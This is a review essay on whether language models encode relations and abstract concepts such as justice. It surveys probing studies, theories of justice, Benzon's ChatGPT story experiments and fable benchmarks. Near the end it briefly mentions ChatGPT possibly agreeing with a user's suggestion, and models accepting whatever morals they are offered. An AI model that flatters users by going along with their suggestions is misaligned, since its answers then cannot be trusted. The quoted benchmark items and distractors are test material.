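Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the original method on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The approximation agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of the difference without any information about the relation, so the difference does not by itself show that *capital of* is a more linear relation than *father of*.

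They put each subject into a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used the model's derivatives to estimate which tokens the subject's activation made likely. Then they checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. The researchers explain this by salience, since *France* strongly evokes *Paris* but a famous person's name seldom evokes their father's name. This fits the idea of a sum of attributes, if some attributes contribute more than others.

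Salience doesn't explain all the results. Although no name is known for its gender, the approximation was good at guessing a name's gender because there are only two possible answers. It seemed good at naming people's universities only because the measure covers just the first token of the answer, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what W and b each contribute to the approximation. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The full approximation gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they replaced Ws with the corresponding term from the largest-city relation and kept the b for capitals, the result was still correct for 12. Using the b for capitals alone produced no correct answers. So for these two relations, Ws seems to supply what the model associates with the country, and b determines which part of it becomes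 the answer.

The offset matters less for relations between forms of a word. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the matrix works nearly as well alone as it does with the offset. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of probe and found linear relations in several cases in two models. Relations involving language appeared in early layers, while those involving truth were clearest in the middle layers. Rephrasing the question made only a slight difference.

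### Broader and narrower concepts

The backwards step that Hernandez and colleagues used for editing can also produce a direction for a concept. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, took the object vectors for France from many prompts about French cities, sent them back through the inverse of W and averaged the results. This gives a direction for *located in France* among the activations of cities. They classified a new city by finding the country whose direction best matched the city's activation. In Llama 2 7B, this method was right 81% of the time over a range of relations, compared with 73% for an ordinary linear classifier. In 78% of cases, subtracting one direction and adding another, such as replacing England with France for London, changed which answer the model rated more likely.

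*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* extends this method to whole hierarchies, such as Tokyo within Japan, Japan within Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia within Asia. The researchers built hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the correct parent 75% of the time, and edits shifted the model's preference to a new parent 56% of the time. Random edits of the same size almost never worked. When the researchers shuffled the parents in the test data, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models, so the method did more than distinguish broad terms from narrow ones.

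If a model holds relations in a hierarchy, changing an item's immediate parent should also change the levels above it. For example, a model edited to place Cairo in Japan should also place it in Asia. Such edits had some of these effects on higher levels, but not reliably in every domain and model.

Research topics are the closest of the five domains to abstract concepts, and the results for them were weaker. The method identified the right parent for 53% to 69% of topics, depending on the model, but edits succeeded at most 19% of the time. A map trained on one domain could often identify parents in another, but editing with it seldom changed the model's predictions. Models therefore seem to encode hierarchies in different directions for different subjects, although the arrangement within each domain is similar.

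A hierarchy can appear in a model's geometry simply because of which words occur together, without a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. The closer two words are in this hierarchy, the more often they tend to occur together. Nava and Wyart prove that word vectors that reflect these statistics must separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, along their strongest directions, and finer branches, such as birds and fish, along weaker ones. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model.

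### Can a probe tell which relation holds?

The relation between *owl* and *bird* has a direction, since every owl is a bird but not every bird is an owl. A count of how often the two words occur together doesn't show that direction. Linguists call *bird* a hypernym (broader term) of *owl*, and *owl* a hyponym (narrower term) of *bird*. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested whether a linear probe can distinguish these two relations from each other and from synonymy and antonymy.

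They took 1,000 pairs of words from WordNet for each of the four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into bland sentences such as "Consider A and B together". The probe sorted the pairs into these five classes using the average activation over the sentence. To prevent it from memorising words, they allowed no base word to appear in both the training and test pairs. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each model, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

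| Relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Antonyms were the easiest relation for the probe to identify in every model, although they are hard to tell from synonyms by co-occurrence alone. In the middle layers of Llama, the activations of two antonyms also had about the same cosine similarity as those of two synonyms. The probe succeeded because it could rely on the few directions in which antonyms differ. Spelling may also have helped, because the selection rules that Diera and Scherp describe don't exclude pairs such as *just* and *unjust*. A probe could learn to recognise a negative prefix without learning anything about opposites in general.

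The probe's accuracy also depended on the wording. On a sentence pattern that the probe had not seen in training, its accuracy in Llama, averaged over layers and relations, dropped from 0.72 to 0.47, though it stayed high at the best layer. Diera and Scherp infer that the information is still there but that the probe's thresholds no longer fit it.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out how the relations are encoded. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features, out of 32,768, to which the probe gave the most weight. Adding these features to sentences about unrelated words was usually enough to make the probe detect the relation, and this worked about equally well for hypernyms and hyponyms. Removing the features affected hyponyms more than hypernyms. For pairs in which the relation held, the researchers measured the probe's margin, which is the score for the correct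 relation minus the highest score for any other relation. On a standardised scale, the margin fell by 0.94 for hyponyms but only 0.18 for hypernyms. The share of all pairs that lost their correct label differed less, at 41% for hyponyms and 35% for hypernyms.

Diera and Scherp attribute this to redundancy. In their explanation, many features carry evidence that one word is broader than the other, so plenty of evidence remains after the strongest features are removed. Most of the evidence that a word is narrower is in a small set of features, and is lost when that set is removed. Another test, in which they swapped the two words in each sentence, seemed to support this. Swapping turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa, so the correct label changes too. In Llama, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on pairs that began as hypernyms and by 24 points on pairs that began as hyponyms.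 They interpret this as a weakness in how models encode hyponyms. But the pairs with the larger drop are hypernym pairs after the swap, so it isn't obvious which relation is responsible for the larger drop.

All these effects are changes in how the probe, a classifier, labelled Llama's activations. Diera and Scherp say explicitly that they didn't test whether removing the features changed what Llama would write. Llama might still complete "An owl is a kind of" with *bird* after losing all 256 features. The asymmetry could also come partly from the probe, since the researchers chose the features by the weight the probe gave them.

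### What word pairs leave out

These methods work on pairs of words or names. Most are used to find one member of the pair from the other, while Diera and Scherp's probe starts from two words and identifies the relation between them. The methods can detect lexical relations, such as the one between *just* and *unjust*, and facts about people and places. The linear map works best when the subject strongly evokes the answer or when there are few possible answers. Few tests have used abstract subjects, and Rohweder and colleagues left out relations whose subjects were words or abstractions because their neutral prompt makes little sense for such subjects.

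Role structure, by contrast, depends on the particular sentence. In "The merchant cheated the girl, so the magistrate made him repay her", the merchant is the one who cheats, but in another story he could be the victim. Linear relational embeddings mostly capture what a model associates with a subject wherever it appears, and Hernandez and colleagues got similar results even when the prompt contained only the subject. A map like this therefore can't recover who cheated whom.

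The sentence also relates three people and two acts at once. We could break it into pairs: the merchant and the cheating, the girl and the cheating, the merchant and the repayment, the girl and the repayment. But a probe that detected all four pairs could still miss that the repayment is *for* the cheating. If the merchant had owed the girl money from an earlier loan and repaid only that, the same four pairs would be present, but nothing would have been done about the cheating.

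## What pattern of relations could amount to justice?

A pattern that amounts to justice should fit both stories Benzon got from ChatGPT, and it shouldn't fit stories about revenge, charity or bad luck. In the market story, a merchant, Rodrigo, cheats his customers with false scales, diluted oils and saffron bulked out with cheap yellow threads. One customer is a girl who saved for months to buy saffron for her sick mother. A spice seller, Marisol, takes the matter to the magistrate. Rodrigo has to reweigh his goods on accurate scales, and the magistrate orders him to repay everyone he cheated and bans him from the market until he can prove his honesty.

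In the blacksmith story, Alden promises a rich man, Garrick, a set of iron gates within a fortnight. Then a poor farmer, Elara, brings him a broken plough just before the harvest. Alden mends the plough and misses the deadline for the gates. Garrick accuses him of breaking his promise, the townspeople take sides, and the mayor calls a meeting. Alden explains that the farmer's livelihood was at stake and that the gates could wait. The mayor supports him, and Garrick apologises.

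The pattern these stories share could be a neighbourhood of associated words, a network of definitions, a role structure, a set of inferences, or a position among other political concepts.

### Associated words

*Justice* often appears near words such as *judge*, *court*, *law*, *rights* and *fair*. Benzon had banned only the word *justice*, and ChatGPT used *fairness* or *unfairly* four times in the blacksmith story and *fair*, *fair-minded* or *fairness* three times in the market story. A model could link both stories to justice from these words alone, without following either plot.

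Associations of this kind do carry some moral information. *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations* presents a method that sorts verbs into fair ones, such as *thank*, and unfair ones, such as *insult*, using existing word vectors without further training. But the fairness of an act rarely depends on the verb alone. If the magistrate instead orders the customers to pay Rodrigo and bans them from the market, the story is about injustice, though nearly all the words are the same. Word associations can show that a story is about justice, but not whether anyone in it was treated justly.

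### Definitions

The first part of ChatGPT's one-sentence definition is that people should receive what is due to them, and the second is that wrongs should be appropriately addressed. The first part fits the blacksmith story and the second fits the market story, so the definition covers both stories partly by joining two patterns with "and". The words *fairness* and *moral rightness* might explain what the patterns have in common, but they need definitions of their own.

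Looking up *fair* and *just* leads in a circle much sooner than Benzon's chain from *nation* did. In PropBank, a database of words and the roles that go with them, the University of Colorado's *Predicate* listings define *fair* as "just", and the university's entry for *just* defines it as "ethically/morally fair". FrameNet, a similar database, has an entry for evaluating fairness. In that entry, an action is judged by how just and appropriate it is to the person it affects, according to Framester's *Action*, which republishes part of it.

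Nobody built the databases to explain justice, so the circularity is not a fault in them. A longer network of definitions could avoid it, but it would eventually have to include the statement that selling short weight is unfair to the buyer, which describes who does what to whom.

### Two role structures

We can write the market story as a role structure, with letters for the open slots:

- A wrongs B by taking X.
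- J finds that A wronged B.
- J makes A give X back to B, because of the wrong.

Philosophers call this corrective justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* uses an example much like Benzon's, in which Bill sells Alice faulty goods that he claims are in perfect order. Bill has to compensate her himself, even if a richer third party could do it more easily. Corrective justice requires the person who took X to be the one who gives it back. In the market story, Marisol gives the girl a pouch of pure saffron, so the girl ends up with what she paid for, but this is kindness rather than corrective justice because Marisol was not the one who took X.

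The blacksmith story also has a complaint, an official and an outcome, so we can try to put it into the same slots.

| Slot | Market story | Blacksmith story |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer | Rodrigo | Alden |
| Victim | The customers | Garrick |
| Wrong | Selling short weight and impure goods | Breaking a promise |
| Judge | The magistrate | The mayor |
| Outcome | The wrongdoer repays the victims | The victim apologises to the wrongdoer |

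Read this way, the blacksmith story is about a miscarriage of justice. To read it as ChatGPT intended, we need a different structure:

- H has some X, but not enough for everyone at once.
- B claims X because of P, and C claims X because of Q.
- H gives X to B first, because P outweighs Q.

Here X is Alden's working time, P is Elara's need and Q is his promise to Garrick. This is distributive justice, in which someone divides a good among several claimants by some standard, such as equality, desert or need. Aristotle's example is a shortage of flutes, which he thought should go to the best players. The market story doesn't fit this structure either, because nobody in it is competing for a scarce good, and what Rodrigo owes the girl doesn't depend on how badly anyone else needs the money.

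The stories do share a public hearing. A hearing's fairness is a matter of procedural justice, which concerns how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. When a coin toss settles which team starts a game, a fair procedure is all that justice requires. But if a magistrate heard everyone out and then wrongly ruled for Rodrigo, the story would still have the same sequence of complaint, hearing and ruling. The blacksmith story would also still be about justice without the meeting, because Alden's choice was as just or unjust before the mayor called it as afterwards.

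The only description left that covers both stories is that each person gets what is due. We can even write it with slots, by loosening a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for desert:

B is due X by virtue of P.

The customers are due their money because they lost it to a cheat, and Elara is due Alden's time because she needs it. But Garrick is due his gates because they were promised to him, and the formula gives no way to choose between his claim and Elara's. That choice depends on what counts as being due, which is as abstract as justice itself.

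### Frames, plot units and relational categories

Researchers recorded patterns like these long before language models existed. The FrameNet database grew out of the work of Charles Fillmore, the linguist from whom Hays borrowed the example of the janitor and the key. *FrameNet II* (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016), the database's manual, describes frames as "story fragments" that people draw on to understand words. *Avenger*, for instance, evokes the Revenge frame, which has five roles: an Avenger carries out a Punishment on an Offender for an Injury that the Offender inflicted on an Injured Party. *Retaliate*, *get even* and *vindictive* evoke the same frame. The database contains more than 1,000 frames and over 200,000 sentences in which annotators have marked the roles.

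The market story fills every role in the Revenge frame but doesn't fit the frame, which also requires that individual or group opinion, not law, justify the punishment. Rodrigo is the Offender, his cheating is the Injury, the customers are the Injured Party, and the repayment and the ban are the Punishment. The magistrate can be the Avenger, because the Avenger need not be the victim. Revenge and the magistrate's ruling can therefore have the same participants and events and differ only in what justifies the punishment.

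Roles alone also don't separate justice from injustice. PropBank's roles for *just* are someone who acts, a fair action and someone affected by it, and an unfair action would need the same roles. Similarly, in FrameNet, Ruppenhofer and colleagues don't put two words in different frames simply because they are opposites.

In *Plot Units and Narrative Summarization* (1981), the computer scientist Wendy Lehnert tried to capture whole plots with a much smaller vocabulary. She marks each event as + if it pleases a character and − if it displeases them, and uses M for a mental state such as a wish. Links show, for example, that an event motivated a wish or that a wish led to an event. In one of her examples, John's car won't start (−), he wants to get it going (M), and his neighbour Paul starts it for him (+). With Paul's states added, this becomes an *honoured request*, one of the recurring patterns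 she calls plot units. Others include retaliation, obligation and the broken promise.

Plot units can pick out a concept that a text doesn't name. Lehnert asked people to summarise a story in which Bill loses a promotion to John, starts a successful company, and later spitefully refuses John a job. By her analysis, nine of the ten summaries conveyed retaliation, although four of the nine never mentioned spite. Those four conveyed it through the order of events and words such as *so* and *because*. Readers need the same ability to recognise an unnamed concept in Benzon's stories.

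In Lehnert's notation, the core of the market story is a reversal:

- Rodrigo: + when he cheats, − when he has to repay.
- The customers: − when he cheats them, + when he repays them.

Suppose an honest merchant wins trade from a rival by selling better spices. The rival bribes the magistrate, who seizes the merchant's earnings and gives them to the rival. The merchant goes from + to − and the rival from − to +, just as Rodrigo and his customers did, but here the reversal is an injustice. The notation shows who gains and who loses, but not who was entitled to what.

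The blacksmith story has yet another pattern, with an honoured request in Elara's part and a broken promise in Garrick's. The market story arguably contains an honoured request too, since the magistrate acts on Marisol's complaint, but so does the story of John's car, which has nothing to do with justice.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's idea of a *relational category* allows for more variety, because the members of such a category share a relation to other things and need not resemble one another. A bridge can be made of rope or concrete as long as it connects two places. If justice is a relational category, it doesn't matter that one story is about fraud and the other about a plough. But the stories must still have a relation in common, and the only candidate is that someone gets what is due. One of the things this relation connects is a standard for judging the scene, which is not in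 the scene itself, whereas a bridge and the two banks of a river are.

### What follows from calling something unjust

Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning consists in the inferences people draw from it, so another candidate for the pattern is everything that follows when someone calls an act unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several consequences. There is a strong and perhaps decisive reason not to do the act. Some person or institution is responsible, so calling it unjust when cancer kills a talented young person is only a metaphor. The agent has wronged whoever didn't get their due, and that person can demand what they are owed, whereas people can only ask for charity. Usually the victim or a third party may also force the agent to provide what is owed.

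All of this is true of Rodrigo's cheating. For the blacksmith story, we can ask whether Alden would have wronged Elara if he had finished the gates first and she had lost her harvest, and whether the mayor could have forced him to mend the plough. If not, his help was closer to charity, and it's doubtful that the story is about justice. Alden himself tells the meeting about the value of compassion. Inferences let us raise this doubt, which we couldn't do with role structures and plot units.

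These consequences still don't determine which acts are unjust, because two people could agree on all of them and disagree about Alden. Some of the consequences also have exceptions. For example, parents should be fair when they give presents to their children, but nobody may force them to be. Others are disputed. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that an injustice can arise from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, even if no individual acts wrongly. Critics reply that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, which makes sense only against someone who is to blame.

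### Equality, liberty and other neighbours

These disputes tend to follow political lines. The political theorist Michael Freeden analyses ideologies by their morphology, the way they arrange their concepts. As Asghari and Biały summarise his approach in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, an ideology is a network in which people understand each concept in a particular way and treat some as more central than others. Liberalism, for example, gives a central place to freedom and progress, and conservatism to tradition and gradual change. On this view, the pattern for justice would be its position in such a network.

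The twentieth-century American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick relate justice to other concepts in very different ways. Rawls connects it closely with equality. In his theory, social and economic inequalities are just only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities most benefit the people who are worst off. Nozick connects justice with individual rights, especially property rights. He accepts any degree of inequality, provided that people acquired their holdings justly, transferred them voluntarily and put right any past violations.

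Unlike the others, this candidate explains why the townspeople in Benzon's stories were divided between Garrick and Elara. People who give contracts a central place will tend to side with Garrick, and people who give need a central place will tend to side with Elara. Hardly anyone would defend Rodrigo, since false scales violate property rights and also hurt the poor. We should be careful about assigning the two sides to the two philosophers, however, because Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applies his principles to the major institutions of a society and warns that they may not work for private dealings, such as a blacksmith's with his customers.

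Asghari and Biały tested whether language models can distinguish these two positions. They described a world of thinking geometric shapes, in which shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council and no shape can influence how many angles it gets. They then asked seven models how to make this world just according to Rawls, and according to Nozick. As far as they could tell, nobody had written about the case before, so the models couldn't repeat an existing answer. Asghari and Biały graded the replies much like student essays, on whether each model recalled the theory, applied it to the shapes and reflected on its own answer.

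All seven models recalled Rawls's theory, and five applied it successfully. Four recalled Nozick's and four applied it successfully, though not the same four. Gemma 2 27B only partly recalled Nozick's theory but applied it correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B recalled it but applied it badly. Some of the smaller models mixed up the two philosophers. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, credited Nozick with "justice as fairness" and the principle about benefiting the worst off, which are both Rawls's.

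Only QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded in every respect. For Rawls, it compared the number of angles to natural talent. It first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles, then pointed out that Rawls would also allow the advantages of triangles if they benefited everyone else. For Nozick, it concluded that the system is just if the shapes acquired their angles justly and nobody violated anyone's rights. It added that Nozick's theory doesn't fit the case very well because it is about property and transactions.

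These models date from late 2024, and current ones would presumably do better. The grading also seems generous. Asghari and Biały credit Llama 3.1 8B with applying Rawls correctly, although it misread the scenario and proposed giving priority to shapes with fewer angles, which already have the advantage. They take the best answers as a sign that models may contain something like a map of political concepts, but acknowledge that they examined only the models' output and still need to probe the activations. The name "Rawls" in a prompt might also trigger memorized text about Rawls, which a capable model could adapt to triangles. The best answers show that one model could distinguish two conceptions of justice, but not whether it represented both as versions of one concept.

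### One pattern or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether justice is one thing, and their answers lead to different expectations about what researchers should find inside a model. (None of them was writing about language models, so the predictions here are extrapolations.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its best candidate for a common core of justice from Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century Roman legal text that defines justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". It draws four elements from this definition: individuals have claims, others owe them what they claim, someone applies rules consistently, and an agent is responsible for the result. These elements are present whenever people speak of justice, but they are formal and largely leave open who should get what. The article then considers three theories that might unify the rest, based on overall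 welfare, agreement and equality, and concludes that none of them accounts for most of our considered convictions. If this is correct, a model could have one pattern for justice in general, but it would represent only formal features, such as the fact that Elara and Garrick have competing claims. Other patterns would have to determine whose claim wins.

Rawls reaches a similar position by distinguishing the *concept* of justice from *conceptions* of it, an idea he credits to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People with different conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, because each person interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" by their own principles. Rawls admits that separating the concept from conceptions of it settles no important questions. He also complicates the use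 of *fair* as a stand-in for *just*, because he calls his own theory "justice as fairness" but insists that the two concepts are different.

On Rawls's account, a probe that detects whether a story is about settling competing claims should work on both of Benzon's stories. A probe that detects whether the outcome is just should carry over more reliably between texts whose writers share a conception of justice. If this second probe failed on the blacksmith story, the model could lack the concept, or it could be only that the people who wrote the training texts would have disagreed about Alden.

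The philosopher W. B. Gallie expected less agreement. In the 1950s he introduced the idea of *essentially contested concepts*, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, each side giving reasons that the other can recognise as reasons. Social justice was one of his examples. Pojman, introducing a collection of classic writings on justice, likewise calls conceptions of it "systematically contested", though he thinks the concept itself is clear. A model trained on all sides of such an argument would need to learn several patterns to predict what each side writes.

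Averaging over the sides could then mislead researchers. Suppose writers call the outcome just in half of the texts about cases like Alden's and unjust in the other half, but nearly always agree about cheats. A single direction fitted to all these texts would separate honest merchants from crooked ones but barely indicate whether Alden's outcome was just. Researchers might name it the justice direction, although it would mostly reflect the cases that few writers dispute.

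Under Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance*, a concept can lack any feature shared by all its cases. Board games, card games and ball games, for example, resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. The two stories could be related like this through cases that lie between them, such as a trader who promises his last sack of grain to a poor customer and then sells it to a rich one. There would then be no reason to expect a single direction for justice. A probe trained on cheating merchants might work on broken promises, and one trained on broken promises might work on the unfair sharing of scarce goods, while the probe for cheating failed on sharing. It is hard to say where the concept would end, because the market story also resembles revenge and the blacksmith story also resembles charity.

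A pattern for justice could also combine role structures with inferences. False weights, broken promises and unfair shares are very different events, but people react to them in similar ways. The victim complains, bystanders take sides, and someone demands that the offender put things right. A model could predict the rest of such stories more efficiently by converting all these role structures into one internal signal, that someone has not received what is due, and predicting the reactions from that. Stories about different wrongs would then have different patterns in the early layers, where the model represents who did what to whom, and a shared pattern later. A definition of justice might produce the same signal by another route, or it might not produce it at all, since a model can complete a sentence about fairness and rights without computing what anyone is due.

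## What does a model make of a definition, and of a story that never names the concept?

Whatever pattern a model uses for a concept, the model should be able to find the right word from a good definition and identify the concept a story illustrates. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, using dictionary-style descriptions for the first and fables, proverbs and short stories for the second.

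### From a description to a word

A reverse dictionary takes a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and returns the word, *moon*. Hays wanted his translating machine to be able to search its definitions this way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the task to test 67 language models, mainly a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict the next token. Each prompt gave some descriptions of everyday objects, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new description and an arrow. The model had to supply the missing word, and only the expected word or a listed synonym counted as correct.

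Llama 3 70B got 79.5% of the words right with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24, and further examples hardly helped. The reversal curse therefore doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle for common objects.

The model also got 83.0% right when Xu and colleagues replaced the descriptions with new ones written by another model. More surprisingly, it still got 77.5% right when they shuffled the words in each description. Shuffling removes most of the information about who does what to whom, so for everyday objects the words alone must often be enough. They wouldn't be enough for every concept. "A person who owes money to another" describes a debtor and "a person another owes money to" describes a creditor, but the two descriptions contain almost the same words.

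Another test checked whether the model was copying labels from its prompt. The researchers gave it a description with a wrong label, such as the description of the moon labeled "K", and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it gave the right word more often. This happened whether the wrong label was a letter, a random string or an unrelated word. The smaller Llama 3 8B was worse at ignoring wrong labels, especially meaningless ones, and never recovered its usual accuracy.

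Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger model infers a concept partly from its relations to the other concepts in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the correct examples show the model what the task is, so it stops copying the odd label. Neither explanation makes it obvious why, when the label was correct, adding many other examples eventually lowered accuracy to slightly below its level when the prompt didn't contain the answer.

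The researchers took the model's activation at the final arrow, in the next-to-last layer, and used representational similarity analysis to compare prompts that contained different examples. The pattern of similarities with one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern for 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The relations among the objects therefore became almost independent of which other objects the prompt mentioned.

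This is a narrower kind of independence than Benzon's puzzle requires. The examples changed, but the description of each object stayed the same, and every prompt was a list of descriptions and words. The activation also comes from just before the model names the object, so some of the agreement may arise only because the model was about to produce the same words. Still, accuracy and agreement rose together, with a correlation of 0.98.

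Models with more than 70% accuracy on the task had similar patterns of similarities, while those below 50% differed from the better models and from each other. The closer a model's pattern was to Llama 3 70B's, the higher its average accuracy tended to be on other tests of language understanding and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). But larger models tend to do better in general, so this doesn't establish that the shared pattern causes the better performance.

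The pattern also matched human judgements well. On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the model's similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older set of word vectors. On ratings of relatedness, such as that between *judge* and *courtroom*, both scored about 0.75, so the language model's advantage was in identifying words with similar meanings. It did less well when people had to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. It agreed with them 52% of the time, and the highest agreement possible is about 68% because people differ in their choices. It failed most often when people had chosen by colour, which should matter less for an abstract concept like justice than for an object like a banana.

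Most of the descriptions were of concrete objects, 1,854 of them. When Xu and colleagues extended the test to 21,402 concepts from WordNet, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs, accuracy was 71.6%. They suggest that abstract or complex concepts may be harder, but their examples are *have*, *make* and *take*, which are hard to describe mainly because they have so many uses. They list abstract concepts as a subject that still needs study, and warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

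### Benzon's sessions with ChatGPT

Benzon did test ChatGPT on abstract words, but informally. Between 2022 and 2024, he asked it most of his questions only once, and he did not score the answers.

In March 2023 Benzon gave ChatGPT some definitions it had written a few days earlier and asked what they defined. *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT correctly named culture, beliefs, evidence and observation. But for the definition of *nation*, it answered "community", and on a second attempt it suggested an ethnic group. When Benzon proposed *nation*, it agreed. The definition may have been at fault, because Benzon gave back only the part about common ties and shared identity, which fits an ethnic group at least as well as a nation. ChatGPT's original definition also mentioned governments and laws.

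Benzon's first experiments with stories about justice date from December 2022. In one story, a man leads people out of a burning office building, but the press praises the company's chief executive, who did nothing. Benzon asked whether justice was served. ChatGPT said it wasn't, because the rescuer deserved the recognition. When he asked for a version in which justice is served, ChatGPT kept the fire and the rescue but gave the praise to the rescuer, changing only what had made the outcome unjust. However, the original story called the outcome unfair and said the rescuer was cheated of the fame he deserved, and Benzon's question named justice, so ChatGPT didn't have to recognise the concept from events alone.

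Another of Hays's former students asked ChatGPT whether giving someone money is still charity if they say thank you. ChatGPT answered that it is, as long as the giver didn't do it in order to be thanked. Hays's definition restricts the giver's reasons in the same way, and a simple association between charity and giving wouldn't have supplied that restriction.

In 2024 Benzon gave ChatGPT its two stories about justice in a new session and asked what they were about. It described the market story as being about justice, integrity and collective action, and the blacksmith story as being about integrity, fairness and putting the needs of others first. When Benzon then asked whether the blacksmith story could also be about justice, it answered yes and gave four reasons.

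Benzon was satisfied with this answer and noted that his thesaurus gives *fairness* as the first synonym of *justice*. But he had suggested the concept himself, as he had with *nation*, and he didn't try one that fits badly, such as revenge, so a program that tends to agree with its user would have passed his test. ChatGPT's first answer may have been the better one, since it is doubtful that the blacksmith story has the role structure of justice.

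### Fables and their morals

Researchers can score a test like Benzon's if they use fables, because fables come with a moral that can be removed. For *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, and asked models to choose the right moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane reaches into his throat and pulls out the bone. When she asks for her reward, the wolf replies that getting her head out of his mouth unharmed was reward enough. The moral is that one should expect no reward for serving the wicked.

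The researchers designed each wrong answer to attract a model that takes a particular shortcut:

- the moral of another fable with similar characters
- the moral of a different fable, edited to mention traits of the characters in this one
- a moral that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from a list of the characters' traits without seeing the story
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from only the first tenth of the story

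In the fable of the wolf and the crane, one wrong answer is that desperation can turn foes into allies. This fits the beginning, when the wolf is looking for help, but not the end. Nearly all the models chose the moral based on the opening more often than any other wrong answer.

Accuracy ranged from 28.4% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 84.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two variants of the test make the high scores look less impressive. In the first, the researchers replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", which then became the right answer. In the second, they showed the model one moral at a time and asked whether it was the moral of the story. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted morals that were correct.

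| Model | Choosing from five | Correct moral replaced by "none" | Accepted morals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 17.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 12.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 14.7% | 32.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the correct moral 92% of the time, but nearly half of the morals it accepted were wrong. The models' answers were also inconsistent. In about 21% of the cases where GPT-4o chose a wrong moral instead of "none", it had rejected that same moral in the true-or-false test. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 38%. Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest that models tend to accept whatever options they are given. Some of the accepted morals counted as wrong may also have been reasonable, since a fable can have more than one lesson. Either way, a multiple-choice score measures only whether a model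 can choose the best of five morals, which is easier than knowing what the fable is about.

The researchers also altered the fables. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.2% when they replaced the characters with similar ones, such as a mouse with a rat. It fell to 75.7% when they added an empty sentence like "A fact is a fact" at each end of the story and put matching morals among the options. When they combined these changes and added some character traits, it fell to 71.7%. A sentence that adds nothing to the plot can therefore lead a model to choose a moral that merely resembles that sentence.

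The training data for all these models probably included many of the fables, together with their morals. Changing the characters had little effect, which suggests that the models didn't rely only on names, but they could still have recognised a famous plot. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. As Marcuzzo and colleagues point out, a newer model could score higher because of better memory rather than better inference, and new fables would be a fairer test.

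### Stories that share a proverb

Another way to test whether models recognise an unstated concept is to ask them which stories illustrate the same one. *ARN* (2023) introduced 1,096 story triples based on proverbs. The model reads one story and must choose which of the other two has the same message. The matching story is a *near* analogy if it resembles the first on the surface and a *far* analogy if it doesn't.

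*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the hardest kind of triple. The first story is about a problem at work and ends in a reward. One candidate is also about a problem at work but ends in rejection. The other is about a couple who break up, go through hardships and eventually reach their second anniversary. The story about the couple is the right match, although the other candidate shares more vocabulary with the first story.

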